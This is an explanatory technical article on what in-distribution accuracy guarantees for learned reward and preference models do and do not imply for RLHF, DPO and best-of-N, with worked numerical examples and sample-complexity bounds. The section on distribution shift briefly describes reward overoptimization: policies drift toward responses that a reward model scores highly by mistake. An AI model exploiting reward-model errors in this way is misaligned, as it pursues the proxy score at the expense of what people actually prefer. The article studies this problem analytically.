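# In-distribution accuracy guarantees for learned reward and preference models

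## How preference models are trained and used

A reward model is a learned function that scores a language model's response to a prompt, with higher scores for responses that people tend to prefer. Developers fit it to records of human choices between responses, then use its scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An in-distribution accuracy guarantee bounds the reward model's average error over prompts and responses of the kind that people compared, but errors can still be large on responses that are rare in that data. Many theoretical analyses of RLHF start from such a bound and derive a claim about the trained language model.

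*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Both projects first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on text that people had written. The resulting model, before any preference training, is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A policy is a language model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The responses that people compare usually come from the reference policy.

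Some developers now train models without a learned reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning using only prompts whose answers a program can check for correctness, so no reward model is needed. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, developers working on checkable reasoning and agent tasks often skip preference tuning. Learned preferences are still used where no program can check the answer, such as for tone, helpfulness or tact.

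### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a developer draws a prompt $x$ from a distribution $\rho$ and samples two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A labeler reads both and picks one. The developer records the result as $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeler picked and $y_l$ is the other.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the labeler preferred its answer. The record doesn't include the labeler's reason. The labeler may have cared about the name, the caution or the fuller sentence, and only many other records can help separate these possibilities. Two different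 models wrote these answers, whereas the theory often assumes that both came from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The labeling distribution is the distribution of prompts and responses from which the labeled comparisons are drawn, whichever models wrote the responses.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward $r^\ast(x,y)$ and that the probability of a labeler preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

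$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^\ast(x,y_1) - r^\ast(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the first response's reward is 1 higher than the second's, labelers prefer the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A function that returns such probabilities is a preference model, so this formula turns any reward model into one.

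Now add 100 to the reward of both responses. The gap is still 1 and the probability still 73%. The same holds for any amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone:

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the scale, which may differ between prompts. If one response scores 4 on one prompt and another scores 2 on a different prompt, those scores can't be used to rank the two responses. Developers choose the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations.

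Fitting runs the formula backwards. The developer looks for the reward model $\hat r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. This amounts to minimizing the average over all $n$ records of the loss

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \hat r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

A record adds 0.31 to the sum if $\hat r$ scores the winner 1 higher than the loser, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 lower. Suppose 100 labelers compared the same pair and 73 chose the first response. The loss would be lowest at a gap of $\log(73/27)$, or 0.99, close to the gap of 1 that the Bradley-Terry formula links to 73%. Real data sets rarely have a hundred votes on one pair, so the reward model has to combine evidence from similar pairs. The reward model is usually a language model in which developers replace the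 layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train the whole network on the comparisons.

The true reward is a modeling assumption. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question whether a numerical true reward exists when people supply only comparisons. If it does exist, it describes the choices of particular labelers, which may not match what is good. Ouyang and colleagues, whose roughly 40 contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, said they were training toward the preferences of those contractors and the researchers instructing them, not toward human values in general.

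### Samples, averages and test error

An expectation under a distribution is an average in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. For a fixed prompt, the expected value of a quantity $f$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\, f(y).$$

The subscript matters because the same $f$ can have a small expectation under one policy and a large one under another.

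Training error is the average error on the records used for fitting, and test error is the average error on held-out records from the same distribution. A large network can memorize its training records, so training error is a poor guide to error on new records. Test error estimates the expected error on a new record from the labeling distribution. Standard theory for both fitting and testing assumes that records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from one distribution and none gives information about the others.

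Real comparison data can violate the independence part of that assumption. To save labor, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time, for 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, all from one labeler and the same nine texts. When the researchers shuffled these pairs into the data as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking together in a single training step prevented the overfitting.

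In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyzed what the best fit recovers from unlimited i.i.d. records. They proved that if some set of scores reproduces the labelers' preferences, and the model is flexible enough to express it, the best fit gives the right preference probability for almost every pair under the distribution of compared pairs. "Almost every" excludes pairs that have no chance of being compared, and the result guarantees nothing about those. When no scores can reproduce the preferences, for instance because labelers favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, the fit is the nearest Bradley-Terry approximation, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

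### Three uses of the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of the ones that score well. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, write the goal as a policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r^\ast(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

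The first average runs over prompts from $\rho$ and the policy's responses to them, and the second runs over prompts alone. Nobody can compute $r^\ast$, so training uses $\hat r$ instead. The second term penalizes the new policy for moving away from the reference policy. KL divergence is the expectation, under the new policy, of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. It is 0 when the two policies agree. If the reference policy gives two responses probability 0.5 each and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.37.

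The number $\beta$ sets the price of movement, and its effect is easy to see because the problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to 1. Take two responses that are equally likely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with learned scores 1 apart. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives the better-scoring one 73% of the probability. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives it more than 99.99%.

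Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs near those on which they had trained the reward model. A policy can also be trained with an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes an RLHF stage in which a public reward model scores the policy's own new responses, with no new human labels.

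Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward instead of the policy. Let $q(x,y)$ stand for the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability. Then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log q(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

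The last term depends on the prompt alone and cancels from every comparison, just as the added 100 did. What remains is the policy's implicit reward,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log q(x,y).$$

The policy's implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times the change in the response's log-probability since training began. Putting this reward into the maximum-likelihood loss gives a loss on the policy itself, which a developer can minimize without reinforcement learning. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser, so that their log-ratios differ by $\log 4$. With $\beta = 1$, the policy implies an 80% chance that a labeler prefers the winner. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chance is 53%.

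Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and samples nothing from the policy during training. It is still in common use. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports one pass of DPO, in 140 updates of 128 pairs each. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, that were trained with DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, GPT-4.1 was the labeler, choosing the winning and losing responses from the outputs of 23 open models. The same mathematics applies, but the "true reward" behind those pairs describes GPT-4.1's choices, and the labeling distribution is a mixture of other models' outputs.

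Best-of-N selection does not change the language model's weights. For each prompt, it draws $N$ responses independently from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, scores each with $\hat r$, and returns the one with the highest score. Sriraman and Block point out that multiplying all the scores by a positive constant does not change the choice, since only their order matters. The procedure is itself a policy, because it defines a distribution over responses for each prompt. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its KL divergence from the reference policy as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.64 for $N = 4$ and 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$.

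### The change of distribution

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data the model receives in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) compares preference optimization to covariate shift, a type of distribution shift in which the inputs change but the rule for labeling them stays the same. For a reward model, this means that the responses would change but labelers would judge them by the same standards.

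Labelers can also change. Ouyang and colleagues divided theirs into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy. This small drop comes from a change in labelers, and it gives little indication of how accuracy would change with different responses.

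Suppose, for example, that $\hat r$ is off by 0.1 on ordinary responses and by 5 on an unusual kind that the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces once in a thousand attempts. The expected error under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $0.999 \times 0.1 + 0.001 \times 5$, or about 0.105. A held-out test of 1,000 comparisons would contain about two of the unusual responses, too few to stand out. Under a policy that produces the unusual kind half the time, the same reward model has an expected error of 2.55.

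Training on $\hat r$ makes a policy more likely to drift towards such responses, because it raises the probability of whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. This can lead to what Gao and colleagues call overoptimization, where the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising. Best-of-N has the same problem without any training. Among 1,000 samples, a one-in-a-thousand response appears at least once with probability 63%, and best-of-N returns it if its mistaken score is the highest. With DPO, the implicit reward may fit the recorded pairs closely, but the trained policy still writes responses that are in none of them.

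Developers can collect comparisons on the new policy's responses and refit the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of their comparisons still used responses from the supervised models. Each new round of optimization changes the policy again, so the reward model's accuracy is still measured on responses from a different policy than the one it is used to produce.

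## Stating what the guarantee says

A statement such as "the reward model is 95% accurate" is incomplete because a reward model's average error depends on which policy generates the responses. A usable claim specifies the distribution of prompts and responses, the target that the scores should match, and the measure of error.

The distribution in the guarantee is normally the labeling distribution. Song and colleagues use a separate symbol, $\mu$, for the distribution of compared responses, then set $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for their main results. That equality does not hold for data such as OLMo 3's, where other models wrote the response pairs. A small average error on those pairs does not by itself imply a small average error on responses from OLMo 3's own reference policy.

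### A three-response example

Suppose there is only one prompt, and the reference policy gives it one of three responses.

| Response | Probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | True reward $r^\ast$ | Learned reward $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.399 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The reward model scores A and B, which make up 99.9% of the reference policy's responses, exactly right. But it gives the top score to C, the worst of the three. Always choosing the top-scoring response would therefore give a true reward of 0, while sampling from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives 0.58 on average.

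### Pointwise and average error

A pointwise guarantee bounds the error for every prompt and response:

$$|\hat r(x,y) - r^\ast(x,y)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

A pointwise guarantee bounds the error on every response, including rare ones, so it needs no distribution. In the example, the smallest $\varepsilon$ that works is 1, the error on C. Song and colleagues point out that the common belief that DPO and RLHF are equivalent often rests on an exact pointwise guarantee, in which DPO's implicit reward equals the true reward everywhere. They call this assumption unrealistic.

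Their own Assumption 4.3 is a bound on the mean squared error under the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y) - r^\ast(x,y)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

The guarantee is stated for DPO's implicit reward plus a prompt-dependent term, and the same bound is used for a separately trained reward model. Each squared error is weighted by the response's probability, so the total in the example is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.399 \times 0 + 0.001 \times 1^2 = 0.001$.

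This does limit the error on individual responses, though only loosely for rare ones. With a single prompt, a response of probability $p$ adds $p$ times its squared error to the average, so its error cannot exceed $\sqrt{\varepsilon/p}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit is 0.04 for A, 0.05 for B and 1 for C. The reward model in the example reaches the limit on C.

### What comparisons can support

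Comparison data alone cannot support Assumption 4.3 as stated, because comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward scale. If the true rewards of A, B and C were all 5 higher than in the table, the developer would collect the same data and fit the same $\hat r$, but the mean squared error of $\hat r$ would be about 25 instead of 0.001.

Song and colleagues acknowledge this. With the Bradley-Terry loss, they write, one can at best hope for accuracy up to a shift, meaning that for each prompt there is some number $c(x)$ for which

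$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y) - r^\ast(x,y) - c(x)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

They set $c(x) = 0$ to show that DPO can fail even under a generous assumption about reward accuracy. Their positive results need only the weaker form of that assumption.

The same guarantee can be written without $c(x)$, as a bound on the squared error of reward differences:

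$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big([\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)] - [r^\ast(x,y_1) - r^\ast(x,y_2)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon'.$$

If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent draws, the left side is exactly twice the shifted error at the best choice of $c(x)$. Both expressions measure how much the error varies among responses to the same prompt, so an error common to all of them cancels. In the example, the learned gap is off by 1 whenever exactly one of the two responses is C. That happens with probability $2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999$, so the squared error of differences is about 0.002.

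The shift is harmless when a developer uses the scores only to choose among responses to the same prompt, but not when the developer discards every response that scores below a fixed threshold. A developer can remove the shift by defining the true reward to average 0 on each prompt under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and subtracting the reward model's average score on that prompt under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Estimating this average requires sampling responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and scoring them, but no new labels.

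Theorists use both forms. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume a small mean squared error with no per-prompt shift, and write that fitting to rewards or to human preference data can achieve it. This is reasonable for directly observed rewards, such as test suite results, but for comparisons it holds only after someone has fixed the zero point for each prompt. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, use the difference form, with both responses drawn from whichever policy produced the data. They apply it to the numerical ratings in a preference data set, and describe it as much weaker than requiring accuracy on every prompt and response. They think a small error is plausible when the ratings come from a fairly reliable evaluator such as GPT-4, but this rests on their judgment of the evaluator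 rather than on a measurement.

### Ranking error

Sriraman and Block drop the size of the rewards and keep only their order. For a fixed prompt and any reward function $r$, let

$$\phi_r(y,y') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(y) > r(y'),\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } r(y) = r(y'),\\ 0 & \text{if } r(y) < r(y'). \end{cases}$$

The ranking error, which they call pairwise win-rate error, is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\,|\phi_{\hat r}(y,y') - \phi_{r^\ast}(y,y')|\,\big].$$

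A pair counts as 1 if the two rewards order it in opposite ways, and as one half if it is tied under only one of them. In the example, the reward model orders A and B correctly but reverses every pair of C and another response, so the ranking error is about 0.2%. If it had tied C with B at 0.7, the error would be 0.16%. The error is measured against the order under $r^\ast$, not against any one labeler's choice, which is noisy.

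Their argument for this measure starts with scale. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by 10 doesn't change which response it picks, but it greatly changes the squared error. The table gives the error in the three-response example for the learned rewards as they are, with 5 added to each, and with each multiplied by 10.

| Measure of error | As given | Plus 5 | Times 10 |
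|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error (pointwise) | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Mean squared error | 0.001 | 25.0 | 28.1 |
| Squared error of differences | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.6 |
| Ranking error | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The Bradley-Terry model partly answers Sriraman and Block's doubt that a numerical reward exists, since it ties the reward scale to how often labelers agree. Anyone who accepts that formula can use comparisons to recover the size of the gaps between rewards, but less can be recovered without it.

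Whether scale matters also depends on how the reward model is used. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, multiplying $\hat r$ by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10, which can turn a mild preference for the better-scoring response into near certainty. A developer could not detect this from a ranking error of zero, so ignoring scale is much easier to justify for best-of-N than for policy training.

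Neither mean squared error nor pairwise accuracy bounds the other. Perfect pairwise accuracy does not bound mean squared error because if $\hat r$ is 1,000 times $r^\ast$, it orders every pair correctly, but its mean squared error can be very large.

For the other direction, Sriraman and Block construct a case with many nearly equal responses. The reference policy produces an excellent response with probability $p$, and otherwise one whose true reward lies between 0 and $\varepsilon/2$. The learned reward is the true reward plus or minus $\varepsilon$, with the sign chosen at random, so its mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$. But when two of the low-reward responses get opposite signs, the signs alone determine their learned order, which is wrong for half of these pairs. The ranking error is therefore at least $(1-p)^2/4$, or about 20% for $p = 0.1$, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

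Those mistakes lose little, because the reversed responses differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ in true reward. But mistakes can lose much more even when the ranking error is low. If the true reward of C were $-1{,}000$ instead of 0, the order of the three responses would be the same and the ranking error would still be 0.2%, but the mean squared error would rise from 0.001 to about 1,002, and choosing C would lose more than 1,000 in true reward. Sriraman and Block prove more generally that, for any method of selecting among sampled responses, there are cases in which the ranking error is tiny and the regret, the expected true reward lost compared with a better policy, is arbitrarily large. The proof needs rewards with no upper limit, whereas most analyses assume a bounded range. They prefer to judge a policy by its win rate, the probability that its response beats one from a comparison policy,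 and a low ranking error is informative about that.

### All prompts or each prompt

The bounds of Song and colleagues average over prompts as well as responses. Huang and colleagues define the error separately for each prompt:

$$\varepsilon^2_{\text{RM}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y) - r^\ast(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

This is still an average over responses, so it is weaker than a pointwise guarantee. The average of $\varepsilon^2_{\text{RM}}(x)$ over prompts from $\rho$ is the quantity in Assumption 4.3.

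A reward model with a small average error can still be useless on some prompts. If the mean squared error over all prompts is 0.001, the error could be 0.001 on every prompt, 0.1 on one prompt in a hundred and 0 on the rest, or 1 on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the rest. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mean squared error cannot exceed 1, so in the last case the model is as wrong as it can be on those prompts. They might all concern one medical condition or be in one language. The average is of little use to users who ask mainly about that condition.

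Huang and colleagues bound the loss for each prompt $x$ in terms of $\varepsilon^2_{\text{RM}}(x)$, the reward model's mean squared error on that prompt. A developer who has measured only the average error cannot compute the bound for a particular prompt, but can average the bounds over prompts to make a claim about typical prompts. They also describe mean squared error as arguably the most common way to formulate reward error but perhaps not the tightest, so their bounds may be too cautious.

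### Whose choices the true reward describes

The third part of a claim is its target, $r^\ast$. Huang and colleagues let $r^\ast$ stand for agreement with human preferences, passing a proof checker or passing a set of software tests. The first depends on whose preferences are used, since people may disagree, whereas a proof checker gives the same definite answer whoever runs it.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a draw from a population. The probability that the label favors one response is the share of annotators who prefer it, so a 60–40 split between two camps looks the same in the data as one uncertain person who leans 60–40. The paper notes that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which turns 60–40 into 100–0 and changes the target the model is fitted to.

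*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity or instructions. The instructions varied in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, where people compared responses for helpfulness in one part and for harmlessness in another. A reward model fitted to both parts gives each response a single score, and its true reward blends the two criteria in a way that nobody explicitly chose.

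Their main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but can seriously harm students who need the money.

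Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2, yet 80% of users would choose the response without the mention. Halpern and colleagues show that this problem is general. Even with only two responses and exact knowledge of how the population splits, comparisons are not enough to determine which response has the higher average benefit unless the probability of a choice rises linearly with the difference in benefit, which it does not in the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model could therefore match the pooled choices perfectly on every response and still give a higher score to the one with the lower average benefit.

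### When no true reward exists

The Bradley-Terry formula requires more than a consistent order. If labelers prefer D to E 73% of the time and E to F 73% of the time, each reward gap is about 1. The gap between D and F is then about 2, so labelers must prefer D to F 88% of the time. If they do so only 75% of the time, their preferences have a clear order but no true reward in the Bradley-Terry sense.

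Sometimes the majority's preferences don't form an order either. Suppose a third of labelers rank three answers to the same question, from best to worst, as terse, chatty, detailed, another third as chatty, detailed, terse, and the rest as detailed, terse, chatty. Then two thirds prefer terse to chatty, two thirds chatty to detailed, and two thirds detailed to terse. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it arises even though every labeler is consistent.

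Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving exact ties aside, some score agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if there is no such cycle. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. If three or more labelers rank $n$ responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. This still holds if some responses are better than others, as long as their advantage stays within fixed limits.

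These figures probably overstate the problem for prompts with a clearly right answer, where labelers' rankings are far from random. A single cycle among hundreds of responses also doesn't necessarily make the average error large. For matters of taste or politics, an analyst has less reason to assume that a true reward exists. Song and colleagues assume there are no cycles, to keep the analysis simple.

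If the assumption fails, $r^\ast$ can still mean the best-fitting score, which a fully flexible reward model would reach with unlimited comparisons. Siththaranjan et al. and Halpern et al. explain that this score always orders responses by their Borda count. The Borda count of a response is the probability that a random labeler prefers it to a random response from the comparison data, with a tie counted as half.

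The Borda count depends on which responses people compared, so the target changes with the labeling distribution. Suppose the compared responses are terse, chatty and detailed with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their Borda counts are 0.53, 0.42 and 0.55, so the detailed answer ranks first, helped by its frequent wins over the common terse one. If the probabilities change to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the counts become 0.55, 0.53 and 0.42, and the terse answer ranks first even though no labeler's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which adding paraphrases of one answer to the compared set can change the scores of the others.

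If all three answers are equally common, every Borda count is 0.5 and the best-fitting scores are equal. According to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), the randomness of training would then probably leave one option with a slightly higher score, and the language model would favor it for no good reason. Even a reward model that scored all three equally, and so had zero error in all four forms when measured against the best-fitting score, would predict a 50–50 split on every pair when the real split is 67–33. A claim of accuracy that uses the best-fitting score as its target leaves out this gap between the score and the preferences it summarizes.

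A developer can avoid the problem by making the preference probabilities the target, since these exist for any population. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends learning a preference model that reads both responses together instead of scoring each separately, which lets it represent a cycle. An in-distribution guarantee for such a model bounds the average error in the predicted probability, and by that measure the equal scores above are off by 17 percentage points on every pair of different answers. However, a cycle has no highest-scoring response for a policy to aim at, so the developer also needs a different training goal.

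## How many comparisons the guarantee takes

A reward model fitted by maximum likelihood meets the difference form of the guarantee, given enough comparisons and some conditions on them. Song and colleagues state this as their Lemma A.2. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the comparisons,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big([\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)]-[r^\ast(x,y_1)-r^\ast(x,y_2)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{c\,\kappa^2\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}.$$

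Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward class, or the set of functions from which the developer chooses $\hat r$, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of functions in that class. $\delta$ is the chance that an unlucky sample breaks the bound, $\kappa$ measures how hard it is to infer reward differences from preference probabilities, and $c$ is a constant that is the same for every problem.

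The lemma comes from *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which follows a proof in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023). The 2023 version allows the two responses in a pair to come from different sources. The proof doesn't depend on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the bound holds for whatever kind of pair the labelers saw.

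### From likelihood to preference probabilities

Let $p_r$ be the probability that the first response wins under the Bradley-Terry formula with reward function $r$. The first step of the proof shows that $p_{\hat r}$ is close to $p_{r^\ast}$ on average.

Suppose the class contains $r^\ast$, and take another function $r$ that gives clearly different probabilities. In a small sample, $r$ may fit the labels better than $r^\ast$ by luck. To see how fast that chance shrinks, let

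$$h^2(r) = 1-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{p_r\,p_{r^\ast}}+\sqrt{(1-p_r)(1-p_{r^\ast})}\Big],$$

where the average is over compared pairs. This is 0 only if the two functions give the same probabilities on those pairs. For $N$ independent comparisons, the expected square root of the likelihood of $r$ divided by that of $r^\ast$ is $(1-h^2(r))^N$, which is at most $e^{-N h^2(r)}$. By Markov's inequality, $r$ fits at least as well as $r^\ast$ with at most that probability.

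Adding up this chance over the whole class shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function with $h^2(r)$ above $\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)/N$ fits worse than $r^\ast$. The maximum-likelihood choice $\hat r$ fits at least as well as $r^\ast$, so it is not one of them. The squared gap between two probabilities is at most twice the corresponding $h^2$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_{\hat r}-p_{r^\ast})^2\big]\le \frac{2\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}.$$

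The published lemmas leave the constant unspecified, but this version of the argument gives 2. For a class of a million functions, $\delta = 0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, the right side is 0.00037, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points. A class of a trillion functions would raise the error only to 2.5 points, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class size.

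### From preference probabilities to rewards

The second step turns an error in probability into an error in reward, and it takes many more comparisons. The Bradley-Terry curve is steep near a reward gap of 0 and almost flat at large gaps. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the preference probability, but raising it from 5 to 6 moves it only from 99.3% to 99.8%. To tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 6, a developer has to determine whether labelers pick the worse response about seven times in a thousand or about two.

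The constant $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the curve over all possible gaps. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, gaps can be as large as $2R$, and

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\sigma(2R)\,(1-\sigma(2R))}=e^{2R}+2+e^{-2R}.$$

An error in a reward difference is at most $\kappa$ times the error in the preference probability. Squaring gives the $\kappa^2$ in the lemma, with $c=2$. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to bring the bound down to 0.033, still with a class of a million functions and $\delta = 0.01$.

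| Largest reward $R$ | Preference probability at the largest gap | $\kappa$ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 5.1 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 88% | 9.5 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 57 | 3.5 million |
| 3 | 99.75% | 405 | 181 million |

Raising $R$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of comparisons required by about 1,800. Some of that increase comes from requiring the same absolute error over a wider range of rewards. If the allowed squared error grows ninefold, in proportion to the square of the range, the factor is still about 200. With only 100,000 comparisons at $R=3$, the bound on the squared error is 61. That bound is useless, because a model that gave every response the same score would have a squared error of at most 36.

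The bound is conservative because $\kappa$ depends on the largest possible reward gap, even if almost all compared pairs are close. Theorists often assume this gap is small. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), for instance, assumes true rewards lie between 0 and 1, which gives the first row of the table. Real responses can differ much more. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that one response often beats another almost every time, which implies a very large reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. The paper argues that the exponential growth in the number of comparisons is a limitation of earlier algorithms, not just of their analysis, and presents an algorithm, SE-POPO, that avoids it. But SE-POPO gathers new comparisons as it learns, so it doesn't help a developer who has a fixed data set.

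The second step also requires the learned rewards to stay within the range, because a learned gap far outside it would lie on an even flatter part of the curve. Developers can clip the scores of a separate reward model to keep them within it. But Song and colleagues note that no natural class of policies guarantees such a limit for DPO's implicit reward.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof multiplies probabilities across comparisons, so it requires the comparisons to be independent. For the InstructGPT rankings, counting every pair could put $N$ above a million, but the number of training prompts, 33,000, is a safer value for $N$.

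Independence matters less if each label is a fresh draw given its pair, even when earlier labels influenced which pair was chosen. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a similar bound for data collected over $T$ rounds. The sum of squared errors in reward differences over the pairs collected so far is at most $2e\log(N_{\mathcal{R}}T/\delta)$, where $N_{\mathcal{R}}$ measures the size of the reward class. This bound applies to the pairs the algorithm collected, which may differ from those a later policy produces.

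The proof also assumes that the reward class contains the true reward (realizability). Without this assumption, $\hat r$ may fit worse than $r^\ast$, and some error remains however much data the developer collects. Pukdee and colleagues bound this error, and one term in their bound grows with $\kappa^2$ times the mean squared error in preference probability of the best function in the class. If that function is typically off by 2 percentage points, the product is 0.036 at $R=1$ and 66 at $R=3$. A small error in preference probabilities can therefore make a guarantee about rewards useless while barely weakening one about preferences.

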